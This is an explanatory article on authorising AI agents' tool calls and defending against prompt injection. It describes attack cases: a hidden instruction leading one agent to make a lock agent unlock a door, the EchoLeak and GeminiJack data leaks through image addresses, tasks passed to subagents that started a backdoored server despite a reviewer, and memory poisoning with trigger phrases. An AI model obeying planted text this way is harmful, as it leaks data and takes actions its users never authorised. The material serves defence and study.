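*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November 2026, the NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, had released a summary of the comments but not the planned practice guide. The centre invites further comments on a rolling basis through its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI.) NIST has also issued a draft on protecting tokens, NISTIR 8587. It argues that organisations can already use tightly scoped tokens with a single audience.

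MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. The June 2025 version of its specification makes authorisation optional, but sets requirements for servers that implement it over a network. The agent's software must state which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. These rules limit where a stolen token can be used, but they don't determine which rights a task needs. MCP servers that run on the user's own machine usually take credentials from local settings instead, which can lead to exposed keys like those GitGuardian found. NIST notes that the protocol also warns against requesting passwords or other sensitive data through its feature for asking users for more information.

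David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing, which is stricter than any of these rules. If an agent with access to the finance database opened an email from outside the company, it would have to lose that access before the model could act on the text. Token exchange can supply a narrower credential, but the agent's software must track where the text came from and stop using the broader token.

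## Authorising each tool call

A credential limits what an agent can do in a service, but the calls it allows can carry very different risks. With the same refund tool and credential, an agent can return £20 to a dissatisfied customer or send £20,000 to a stranger. Something therefore has to check each call, including the amount and the account, before it takes effect.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with specific values for a specific user. Many systems also check calls against a schema, which describes the form the values must take. If the schema requires an account number to have eight digits, a call containing an attacker's eight-digit account number will pass that check.

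*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides least privilege into five levels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Question | Answer for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the agent see? | Order search and refunds |
| Invocation | Does this step need the tool? | Only if the customer has asked for a refund |
| Argument | Which object, recipient and amount? | This order, the original card, at most £20 |
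| Data | How much of the result does the model receive? | A confirmation without the card number |
| Delegation | What may a sub-agent do? | Search orders but not refund them |

Code outside the model should make the final decision on each tool call, because the model reads text that attackers can write. If an email can cause the model to refund a stranger, it may also cause the model to approve that refund. The outside code can check the call against a rule and the user's permissions, and the result does not depend on how persuasive the email was. Every call has to pass through this code, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

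### When the agent has access and the user does not

Hardy's compiler could write to a billing file that its user had no right to change. Siu and colleagues express the same situation in terms of the set **R** of permitted pairs, which also defines the edges of their access graph. For a user *u*, an agent *a* and a resource *r*, the condition is

(*u*, *r*) ∉ **R** and (*a*, *r*) ∈ **R**

A violation is possible when the agent is permitted to access a resource *r* but the user *u* is not. It occurs when the agent accesses *r* while carrying out a task for *u*.

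Suppose an office has 40 users and 100 folders. Each user may open five folders, but they all use an agent that can open all 100. There are 40 × 100 = 4,000 user-folder pairs, of which 40 × 5 = 200 are in **R**. The condition holds for the other 3,800. If users asked for folders at random and the agent always complied, 95% of requests would lead to a violation.

The office can prevent these violations by having the agent's software check that the pair is in **R** before opening a folder, and refuse if it is not.

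| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Folders one user can reach through the agent | 100 | 5 |
| User accounts that give access to a particular folder, on average | 40 | 2 |
| Pairs for which the agent would commit a violation | 3,800 | 0 |

The software must take the user's identity from the login session and the permissions from the office's own records. Siu and colleagues give an example in which a malicious document adds a note to an agent's memory that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later asks for a database she isn't allowed to use, the agent finds the note and gives her access. If the software had checked the real permission table, it would have refused her request.

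Authorisation must also cover everyone who will receive the agent's answer. If the agent posts a summary of a folder in a chat channel with three members, all three need permission to open that folder. Siu and colleagues call this requirement data isolation, one of four properties an action must have to count as secure in their framework. The others are task alignment (the agent still pursues the user's goal), action alignment (the action serves that goal) and source authorisation (the instruction came from someone entitled to give it). They classify the confused deputy as a failure of source authorisation, but their formula for that property accepts any instruction from a logged-in user. Under their formal definitions, the confused deputy violates data isolation instead, because the user's request goes to a resource the user may not access. A developer who implemented only the source check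 would therefore miss it.

Checking alignment requires a judgement about purpose, which no program can yet make reliably. The folder check needs only the user's identity, the folder's name and the permission table, so it is a good control to build first. But it does not stop the agent from sending one of the user's own five folders to an outsider after the user opens a document with hidden instructions. The user is allowed to open that folder, so the condition for a confused deputy isn't met.

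### What common frameworks check

Many developers build agents with a framework that handles the exchange between model and tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of fixed versions of three such frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none includes code that, by default, checks the values in a tool call and refuses unauthorised calls before they take effect.

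LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can add a step for human approval. LlamaIndex also checks that the named tool exists. If it doesn't, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on the API key's limits, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplied.

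To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to one chosen by an attacker. LangChain made the change in a simulated merchant system, and LlamaIndex did the same in a similar test. These tests show only what the frameworks do once a model has been misled. For how often models are misled, the paper cites a companion test of 27 models. The cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models, although some flagship models did much worse. A single author wrote all the attack texts.

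The paper also introduces ScopeGate, a control that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the operator has listed the tool, any restricted values are on their allowlists, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate blocks all other calls, including those that cause an error in the check itself.

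None of 48 prepared attempts to get around ScopeGate succeeded. One of them had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. In another test, an attacking model had 40 rounds of attempts and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls, but ten are too few to establish a low rate of false refusals. A control that wrongly refused one harmless call in five would allow all ten about 11% of the time.

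These results come from one independent researcher testing a control of their own design. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, and it describes defaults, so a particular company may have added the missing check. ScopeGate's published procedure checks values against one set of lists for the agent. In the office example, the folder list would contain all 100 folders, so the operator would have to supply a separate list for each user.

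### How SEAGENT follows information to a tool call

An allowlist considers the values in a call but not where they came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAGENT, which bases its decision on the path that information took before the call. Its developers define privilege escalation more broadly than MITRE does. Let *T*_q be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a request *q*. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ such that

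τ ∉ *T*_q

Actions include messages to other agents and tool calls with all their values. By this definition, a recipe assistant that opens a user's calendar for no reason has escalated its privileges, even if its account may read the calendar. Nobody can list *T*_q in advance for most requests, so SEAGENT looks for risky flows of information instead of calculating it. The developers also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, which leaves out agents that overstep on their own.

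SEAGENT relies on labels that people assign before the agent runs.

| Labelled item | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Tool | Type of action | Read, write or execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
| Tool or document database | Privacy of its content | General or personal |
| Tool, agent or document database | Integrity | Trusted or unfiltered |

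SEAGENT does not label users, but it keeps a separate context, memory and graph for each one so that one user's session cannot influence another's. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. On 80 tools, the model and the human reviewers agreed least about sensitivity, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, but the reviewers rated it moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. A rating that is too low can stop a policy from applying.

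Before a new call runs, SEAGENT searches the graph of calls, results and messages it has recorded so far for paths that match its policies. Each policy specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and a decision to allow, deny or ask the user. The policies in the tests denied four kinds of flow:

- from unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity
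- from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the email tool
- from an unfiltered document database to any tool above low sensitivity
- from an unverified agent, through another agent, to any tool above low sensitivity

For example, if an agent reads an email from outside the company and then tries to change a supplier's bank details, the first policy applies. SEAGENT blocks the change without determining whether the email was hostile.

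SEAGENT checks its policies from most to least specific and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, which contradicts the principle of fail-safe defaults and leaves open any route the policies' authors did not foresee. An operator could add a general policy that denies sensitive calls, with exceptions for known tasks.

### One agent acting through another

The SEAGENT paper also demonstrates privilege escalation between cooperating agents. A user installs a third-party web-search agent on a system that already has an agent for the front door's smart lock. The search agent has no permission to open the door, but it has hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to do so before every search. The lock agent treats the message as a legitimate request and unlocks the door.

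The attack used the lock agent's own permission, and the system didn't check who had started the request. The developers got the same result with a benign search agent that had read a hostile web page. With the third-party agent, SEAGENT finds a path from an unverified agent through the lock agent to a highly sensitive tool, and blocks the request to unlock the door.

This was a case study, not a benchmark with many attempts. The published algorithm also compares a policy only with paths with the same number of nodes, so a wildcard in the middle stands for exactly one node. If the released code works the same way, a message relayed through a second agent would need its own policy. Siu and colleagues' framework doesn't settle how to handle this case either, because it doesn't specify how a user's authority passes from one agent to the next.

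### SEAGENT's results

The developers tested SEAGENT on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and added poisoned documents to the second. They compared it with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs tools in isolation from one another. The table shows attack success rates, with ranges where a benchmark has several categories.

| Attack | Undefended | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
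|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, overall | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful tool use | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned documents, read by the planning component | 50–80% | 43–55% | 0% |
| Poisoned documents, read by an isolated tool component | 50–80% | 3–6% | 0% |

Both benchmarks are older than SEAGENT, so their attacks were not designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew the policies would look for a tool with the wrong label or a flow that no policy covers.

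The developers measured false refusals on harmless tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank. SEAGENT wrongly refused two tasks, or 5% of those that needed three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The developers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real deployments. This would remove the two refusals, but because anybody can edit Wikipedia, it would also allow attacks that the policy was meant to block. An organisation whose agents often act on outside text, for instance by paying invoices that arrive by email, will probably see far more refusals than this test suggests.

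The policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, which fits the abstract's claim that SEAGENT's overhead is minimal. But SEAGENT also needs a memory component, because it clears the agent's context after every round. With this component switched on, tasks with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8, and SEAGENT used about a third more tokens (the units of text a model processes). The share of correct calls fell from 74% to 50% in tasks with two tools, although it rose in the other groups. In the multi-agent test, where conversations were longer, SEAGENT used 32–39% fewer tokens than the undefended system. That test left out labels and policy enforcement, so it provides no evidence about false refusals.

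### Permissions derived from the task

SEAGENT's policies stay the same from one task to the next unless the user adds an exception. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a new set of permissions for each request, using the scopes that services already define for OAuth. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then solves an optimisation problem to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers those calls, treating a scope that permits more calls as more sensitive. It prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't have yet, and blocks calls outside the approved scopes. MiniScope holds the user's credentials, so the agent cannot bypass it.

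The researchers tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, the best commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope added only a few per cent to the running time. But an attacker may already have misled the agent that writes the plan. MiniScope then finds the smallest set of permissions for the attacker's task, and the user has to notice. MiniScope also doesn't stop extra calls within an approved scope, so an agent allowed to send email can send it to anyone.

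A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. An agent might find a report with permission either to search one team's files or to read one manager's files across all teams. Neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope selects a set by cost without discussing whether the best answer is unique. The rule that assigns the costs then determines whose files the agent can read, so somebody in the organisation should review it.

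Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, set limits on the values in a call as well as the tool. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside text. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that decides such logical questions exactly, makes this comparison. Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval.

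Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding three tools, which requires approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits Slack messages to that name, and this change takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this instruction misleads the model into adding the tool for sending email, the solver detects that the change would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

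On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests it approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the figures measure the model-written policies without the protection of the approval rule. The first policy alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a user would see fewer prompts than if every call needed approval.

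### Fixed allowlists

A fixed allowlist needs no model or solver, and an auditor can read it in advance. It suits agents that repeat one narrow task. If a payroll agent pays the same 200 employees every month, the operator can list their accounts, and nothing in a document the agent reads can add to that list. On the ASB benchmark, Shi and colleagues' handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero. Most failures of the model-written policies involved a hostile tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

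The list becomes less useful as the agent's work becomes more varied, because it has to include everything that any task might need. A list that contains only tool names allows too much even for a single task. If the task requires an email to Alice, the email tool has to be on the list, and the agent can then email anybody.

Organisations can also approve too much by allowing a whole agent skill, which is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that an automated analysis of 68,312 published skills found 6,590 (almost 10%) with actions beyond what the user's task required. Allowlisting such a skill would permit those actions too.

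### Asking a person

Zhu and colleagues describe four approaches to user approval in current products. Some products ask before every call, and others ask only before risky ones, such as network access in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Many ask once, when the user connects a service, and some custom agents never ask. Approval at connection grants a capability but doesn't authorise individual calls, because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make.

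Users can judge a call only if the approval screen shows the tool, the exact recipient and amount or the files affected, and whether they can undo the action. The screen should also show where the values came from, because "account number taken from an email received today" is a much better warning than the number alone. SEAGENT's prompt includes the path of information that triggered it. Software outside the model should produce this text from the call itself. Mandiant's testers persuaded an assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and a summary written by that assistant could have repeated the claim to the approver.

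After a person approves a call, the system must carry out exactly that call. If the model can rewrite the call afterwards, or somebody can replace an attached file, the system could carry out something the person never approved.

Even a good approval screen loses its value if people see it too often. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found that 18–60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the type of user. An employee who makes 30 requests a day would see about 5 to 18 prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is hostile. At 18 prompts a day, the employee would approve harmless ones for about 11 working weeks, on average, before a hostile one appeared, and by then would probably be clicking without reading. Zhu and colleagues warn of decision fatigue when a product asks about every call, but their simulation cannot measure attention. For the same reason,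 Progent's result of 0% with human review may not carry over to an office, where the person approving the change mainly wants the task finished.

SEAGENT lets the user permanently allow a pattern, which reduces the number of prompts but means one careless click can create a lasting exception. It is safer to reduce prompts by refusing clearly forbidden calls and allowing harmless reads, both without asking. The remaining prompts should go to somebody who can judge them. For a change of bank details, that may be the finance department rather than the employee who made the request.

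### Harm that a check on each call can miss

A series of permitted calls can still cause harm. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file to a code repository and later makes the repository public. Either step could be part of legitimate work, but together they expose the file. SEAGENT can recognise some harmful sequences because it keeps a graph. But its policy against data theft is written for the email tool, so it would need another policy to stop an agent from copying the same personal data to a shared folder.

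*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes banning dangerous combinations of permissions, in addition to setting a ceiling for each role and using a classifier to identify the task. An organisation could, for example, prevent an agent from having both access to personnel files and the right to send external email. Finding the dangerous combinations is difficult because one hundred permissions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a team can realistically review only those that involve its most sensitive data.

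A harmful choice can also fall within the task. If a user asks an agent to buy a printer, a seller's web page may mislead the agent into choosing that seller's model. The purchase tool, the price and the shop are all permitted. A spending limit would cap the loss but would not stop the agent from buying the wrong printer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot prevent this kind of attack. Progent also does not control what the agent tells the user.

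Letting a model write the policy that restrains it is another weakness. Mellafe Zuvic calls this circular, because the text that corrupts a tool call can also corrupt the permission for it, and so rejects any policy that draws on a model's output. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to Progent, whose policy updates might loosen the rules after a hostile tool result. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses this with the solver, provided that someone competent reviews the policy expansions. The initial policy can still be too broad if the user's request is vague or includes text pasted from an untrusted page.

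Mellafe Zuvic's rule is the safer one for payments, where the operator knows the legitimate accounts. It is hard to apply to tasks like finding out why a website is slow, because each result determines what the agent needs next. The agent may need the server logs, then the database settings, then a colleague's recent code changes. A narrow policy would stop the work at every step, and one covering every possible cause would give the agent access to most of the company's systems.

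*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a compromise for programming agents. Before the agent reads any text from the code repository, the software sets a limit on the agent's authority for the whole task. The agent can later pass some of this authority to sub-agents. The model proposes how much each one gets, so a misled model may give a sub-agent more than its subtask needs, but never more than the limit. For the slow website, the limit could allow the agent to read logs and settings but not change them. The agent could then investigate without interruption, but an engineer would have to approve the repair.

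## Keeping instructions in documents from being obeyed

An agent has to read text from people who have no authority over it, and that text may contain commands. The checks on tool calls described above limit what a planted command can do, but they allow any harmful call the user is entitled to make. Defenders therefore also try to stop the model from following planted commands, or to build the agent so that a command in a document cannot change its actions.

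### Instructions and data in one sequence

Xu and colleagues use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the weakness David C described, the failure to keep instructions separate from content. Chat software puts a marker before each message in the model's input to show whether it came from the system, the user or a tool. But the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give the text after each marker, and the wording of that text also affects what the model does.

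A model cannot ignore every command in a document, since users sometimes want it to follow one. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to have a model follow instructions in one category of text while safely applying them to another. He also argues that a detector that catches 99% of injections is not an adequate security control, since attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

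### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed that a planted command can leak data using only the assistant's ordinary permissions. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email together with internal files. The instructions led Copilot to put internal data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

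Copilot had permission to read whatever the employee could read, so checking the employee's rights would not have blocked any retrieval. Two other controls were missing. Copilot put mail from strangers in the same prompt as confidential files, and the page loaded images from addresses the model had written. Microsoft had restricted those addresses, but one of the Microsoft services it permitted could forward the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customer who had been attacked.

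Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, in December 2025. An attacker could put the instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee ran an ordinary search that retrieved the planted item, the assistant also searched the company's connected mail, calendars and documents, and the results leaked through an image address. Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search and changed how both work with their retrieval systems.

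Researchers found both flaws, so the cases are little evidence of how often criminals use this method. The repairs closed particular routes out of the two products, but the models can still treat content as instructions. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

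### Training models to rank sources

Model developers try to reduce such mistakes by training models to give some sources more authority than others. The training includes examples of conflicts between sources, from which the model learns to prefer the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's published rules rank the company's own rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and by default give no authority to text that a tool returns. Anthropic's rules for Claude use a similar but less strict order.

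This training helps. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports tests of a small Llama model on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Further training reduced the attack success rate from 4.2% to 0.9%, and a second round brought it to zero. The model still completed fewer than a third of its users' tasks under attack, so it was too weak to be a useful agent. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a more capable model trained to resist injections, succeeded only 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo. But *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that the rate rose to 9.0% on a benchmark with more varied tasks and stronger attacks, where the model completed 53% of its tasks, down from about 80%.

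Newer models resist standard attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models without any added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, so some of its resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods to a model have had some success against every leading model tested.

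### When the agent's software raises the rank

A model can rank sources correctly only if the labels are correct, and the agent's own software assigns the labels. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a study of programming agents, shows that this software often gives text a higher rank when it copies it into a new prompt. For example, an agent may read a file and pass a task from it to a subagent. The file entered the agent's prompt as a tool result, but the subagent receives the task as a message from its user.

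The researchers use three ranks:

tool < user < system

Let *P*(*c*) be the rank at which a piece of text *c* first reaches the agent, and *P*ₖ(*c*) its rank after the software has copied it into *k* further prompts. They call it instruction privilege escalation if

*P*ₖ(*c*) > *P*(*c*)

Stored goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect. The agent saves text from a file as a goal or future task, and the software later presents it as a new request from the user, when the original file may no longer be in the prompt. Text can even reach the system rank if the agent installs a new type of subagent whose standing instructions come from an attacker.

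In one test, OpenAI's programming agent Codex read a request to start a server with an obvious backdoor. It inspected the server and refused. When the main agent instead passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server. An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks each action before it runs, rated the action as high risk but approved it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

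He and colleagues tested six programming agents on 13 harmful goals, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and giving an outsider permanent access. They first put the commands in a file at the tool rank and tried three known attack methods. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of agent, method and goal, 14 of them with Gemini CLI. With a reviewer, none succeeded. After delegation to a subagent, every agent reached all 13 goals within ten attempts, with or without a reviewer. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

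| Agent | Model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 64.9% | Not available |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.5% | Not available |

Most failed attempts failed before the text gained a higher rank. Once it had, 87–100% of attempts succeeded. Goals and scheduled tasks also led to all 13 outcomes in the four combinations tested, which covered Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

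The system rank had a less uniform effect. When a subagent's standing instructions stated the harmful step openly, the attacks achieved 55 of 117 goals across all configurations, and Claude Code refused every time. When the harmful step was in a separate script, the attacks achieved every goal with every agent. This result does not isolate the effect of rank, because the agents generally did not open the script to see what it would do.

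The comparison with the tool-rank attacks isn't perfectly controlled either, because the researchers worded their files differently for the delegation tests and adapted them to Claude Code, which was less likely to follow direct requests to delegate. They also say that their attack does not rely on prompt injection, but the main agent still has to act on a harmless-looking suggestion in a file before the software can raise the text's rank. That first step would count as indirect prompt injection under Siu and colleagues' definition.

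The missing control is a record of where text came from that stays with the text whenever the software copies it. A subagent's prompt could then show that a task came from a file, and the reviewer would not mistake the task for the user's approval. In Claude Code, the working agent received the text of a scheduled task, but the reviewer did not.

### Instructions kept in memory

An agent can also trust old text from its long-term memory more than it should. *AgentPoison*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, demonstrated this in 2024 on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. These agents retrieved records of earlier tasks as examples to follow. The attackers added a few harmful records and calculated a trigger phrase whose embedding was close to those of the harmful records. When a request contained the phrase, the agent retrieved these records and tended to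 copy them.

On average, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned, and performance on other requests barely changed. The models are now out of date, and the attackers needed write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger phrase into a request. A 2025 attack called MINJA did not need direct write access. The attacker used the agent as an ordinary customer would, and the agent saved the harmful records to a memory shared with other users.

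In the study by He and colleagues, saved goals and scheduled tasks return to the agent as commands instead of examples. Keeping a separate memory for each user would stop one customer's MINJA attack from reaching another. It would not help if the agent saved text from a hostile document to the memory of the user who opened it, so each record also needs a label showing where it came from.

### Fixing the plan before reading

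Some defences assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, so they limit what that text can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a collection of such designs published by a group from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. These designs are meant to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

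1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that will find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan line by line, calls the tool that fetches the notes. It stores them as a value that the planning model never sees.
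3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, so a command in the notes cannot make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and prepares the email, then checks whether the planned recipient is acceptable before sending it.

If the notes contain a command to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much protection this gives on its own. In 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests, the attack needs a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

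In the other 47, the plan already contains the steps an attacker needs. In Bob's case, a false address in the notes would be enough to send the document to the wrong person, even though the plan was correct and each tool worked as intended.

### Labelling data and refusing actions

CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter updates these labels as it combines values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, use a simple version of this rule. They order the origins from most to least trusted as text written into the plan, values from the user's request, tool results, and output from the quarantined model. A value *y* calculated from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets the least trusted label among them:

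label(*y*) = max(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₙ))

Here a higher label means less trust. Applied to Bob's email, this gives the following labels.

| Value | Origin | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | Written by the planning model | Yes |
| Meeting notes | A file that colleagues can edit | No |
| Bob's address | Extracted from the notes | No |
| Document name | Extracted from the notes | No |

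Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for email might require a trusted recipient. The address fails this test, so the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks the user first. Bob's address would have passed if the user had typed it in the request. The check doesn't depend on detecting an attack in the notes, so disguising the wording doesn't help the attacker. SEAGENT's policies use origin similarly, but its planning agent can read outside text.

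Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that frequent questions can cause the approval fatigue described earlier.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other groups found much larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Garby and colleagues, who also have a competing system, found that with its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed banking runs but finished only 18 of 48 task runs. Without the policies, it finished about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded.

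These figures come from different models, policies and adaptations of the code, so they do not give a single figure for the loss CaMeL causes. An organisation should measure the loss on its own tasks, with the policies it intends to use. Some loss is unavoidable when a policy forbids acting on a document's contents, because some tasks require it.

Planning in advance also makes some tasks harder. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's result before the tool runs, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions and switched off the policies, but CaMeL still reduced success on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which suggests that better planning will recover some of the lost tasks.

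*ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input, partly because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls. The overhead depends on the design, however. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Fides, another system that tracks the origin of data, to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The version of Fides used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

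### Later versions of the design

CaMeL's protection of a single agent does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each using CaMeL without policies. A user asked them to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent had the records summarised. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

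He and colleagues found the same failure in programming agents. When one agent called another, text from a tool became a user's request. Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The first part contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's result. The second part contains labeled values, such as the summary, and is hidden from the receiving agent's planning model.

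| Defence | Average attack success rate across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used this route between agents. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the maintenance tasks was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than that of the separate CaMeL agents. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so the result of zero successful attacks does not show how the design would fare against an attacker who had studied it. Hostile data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, for example by making a condition true.

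CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, whereas CaMeL checks each call as it happens. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a tool that tests whether a rule holds on every path. One of its rules, in simplified form, is

always(send money ⇒ recipient and amount are untainted)

A value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path on which this happens, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. Rules can also cover the order of steps, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT has to approximate loops, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on an actual value, such as whether a particular person may read a file, can only be checked when the program runs.

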